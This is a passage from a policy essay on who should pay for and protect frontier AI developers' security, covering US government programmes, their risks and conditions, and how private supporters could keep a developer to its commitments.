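A frontier developer can afford ordinary protection, and its owners benefit from that protection, so the company should pay for most of its own security. But without outside intervention, it will tend to consider only its own losses and spend too little. Mitch and colleagues add that companies in a highly competitive industry may neglect security if they believe their peers are too.

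Donors would probably do more good by funding research that every developer can use. IAPS (2025) argues for government funding in areas that private companies overlook, including model security. Mitch and colleagues suggest building prototypes of hardware that protects weights from tampering, and testing ways to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. If all the leading developers adopted the results, a thief would have less reason to move from the best-protected company to the next one.

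Governments are the natural source of help that a company can't buy, such as classified intelligence and thorough background checks.

### What the US government offers

Most of the American programmes are new. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the defence law enacted in December 2025, requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states. A bill introduced in June 2025 proposed a similar "AI Security Playbook", which would also have covered how the government might build its own highly secure AI systems, according to congress.wiki (2025). Another section of the defence law orders security standards that will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts, as Lawfare notes.

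The June 2026 memorandum offers more direct help. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, helping to vet staff, strengthening data centres, and doing joint research that companies could not do alone. Any willing company can in principle take part, so the programme need not single out one developer.

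An executive order signed three days earlier set up a voluntary review that lets the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part.

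It is unclear how much help developers receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the funding of some tasks uncertain. The cybersecurity agency CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. By October, CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Interviewees also told Mitch and colleagues that the information companies get from the government is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on.

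Government help can create new places to steal from. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that placing frontier AI work beside nuclear research could let someone who breaks in to steal a company's AI also learn about nuclear-related work. A developer might therefore begin with help that leaves its secrets where they are, such as intelligence briefings, staff vetting and tests on its own premises.

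The government offering this help also wants something in return. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even if they are only subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company in dispute with the Pentagon would not necessarily lose all protection, but its protection would depend on an official being willing to renew the exception.

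Some proposals would make the help more dependable. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) recommend vetting staff according to risk, so that companies can keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. That would avoid one of the larger drawbacks of strict security, though careless officials could easily end up judging risk by nationality.

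### Is private support unaccountable?

Private support avoids some hostility because outsiders don't know about it, but that also means they can't question it. Funders could favour a company in which they own shares, or ask for changes that nobody else would accept. A private understanding is also easy to break, as some of Anthropic's early investors reportedly found, because there is no published promise to point to.

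The objection is mostly right, and it also applies to governments that work in secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models in October, which left it unclear which models the framework covered.

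But very little of this has to be secret. Supporters can publish who gave money, how much, what the company promised and what shares they own, without campaigning for the company. They need to withhold only details that would help an attacker, such as unfixed weaknesses or the layout of the company's network, and an independent auditor can see those. Publishing the rest gives up some of the protection from political attack, but a scandal over hidden funding would probably be worse.

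### Would anyone enforce the conditions?

The harder objection to answer is that withdrawing support also hurts the supporters once a company employs many of the people who care about AI safety and funds organisations that employ others. Some supporters will also own its shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors strongly resisted a board decision that threatened the company.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking a condition of its support and lose 30 if its supporters withdrew. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that they would withdraw, its expected loss is 18, so it keeps to the condition. A few years later, the developer relies on its supporters more and would lose 60 if they withdrew. But the supporters have also come to rely on the developer, and the chance that they would withdraw has fallen to 10%. The expected loss is now only 6, less than the 10 it would gain, so it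 breaks the condition. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more severe penalty can fail to deter if it becomes much less likely.

Supporters can make enforcement more likely by deciding early who will do it. The panel that judges breaches should exclude anyone who works for the company, owns its shares or depends on its grants. An automatic expiry date helps because the endorsement then ends without the panel having to act. Small penalties help too, since a panel that would never withdraw its support entirely might still hold back one quarterly payment.

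Supporters also have good reason to help a second company meet the same conditions, even while endorsing only the first. Researchers could then leave the first company without giving up their work on frontier models, and funders could move their money.

These conditions don't bind a company that no longer needs its supporters' money. A developer with large revenues and public shareholders could ignore a lost research grant. It would probably care more about losing recruits, so the endorsers' strongest sanction may be advising young researchers to work elsewhere. If those researchers would join anyway, for the pay or the chance to work on the best models, the conditions have little force.
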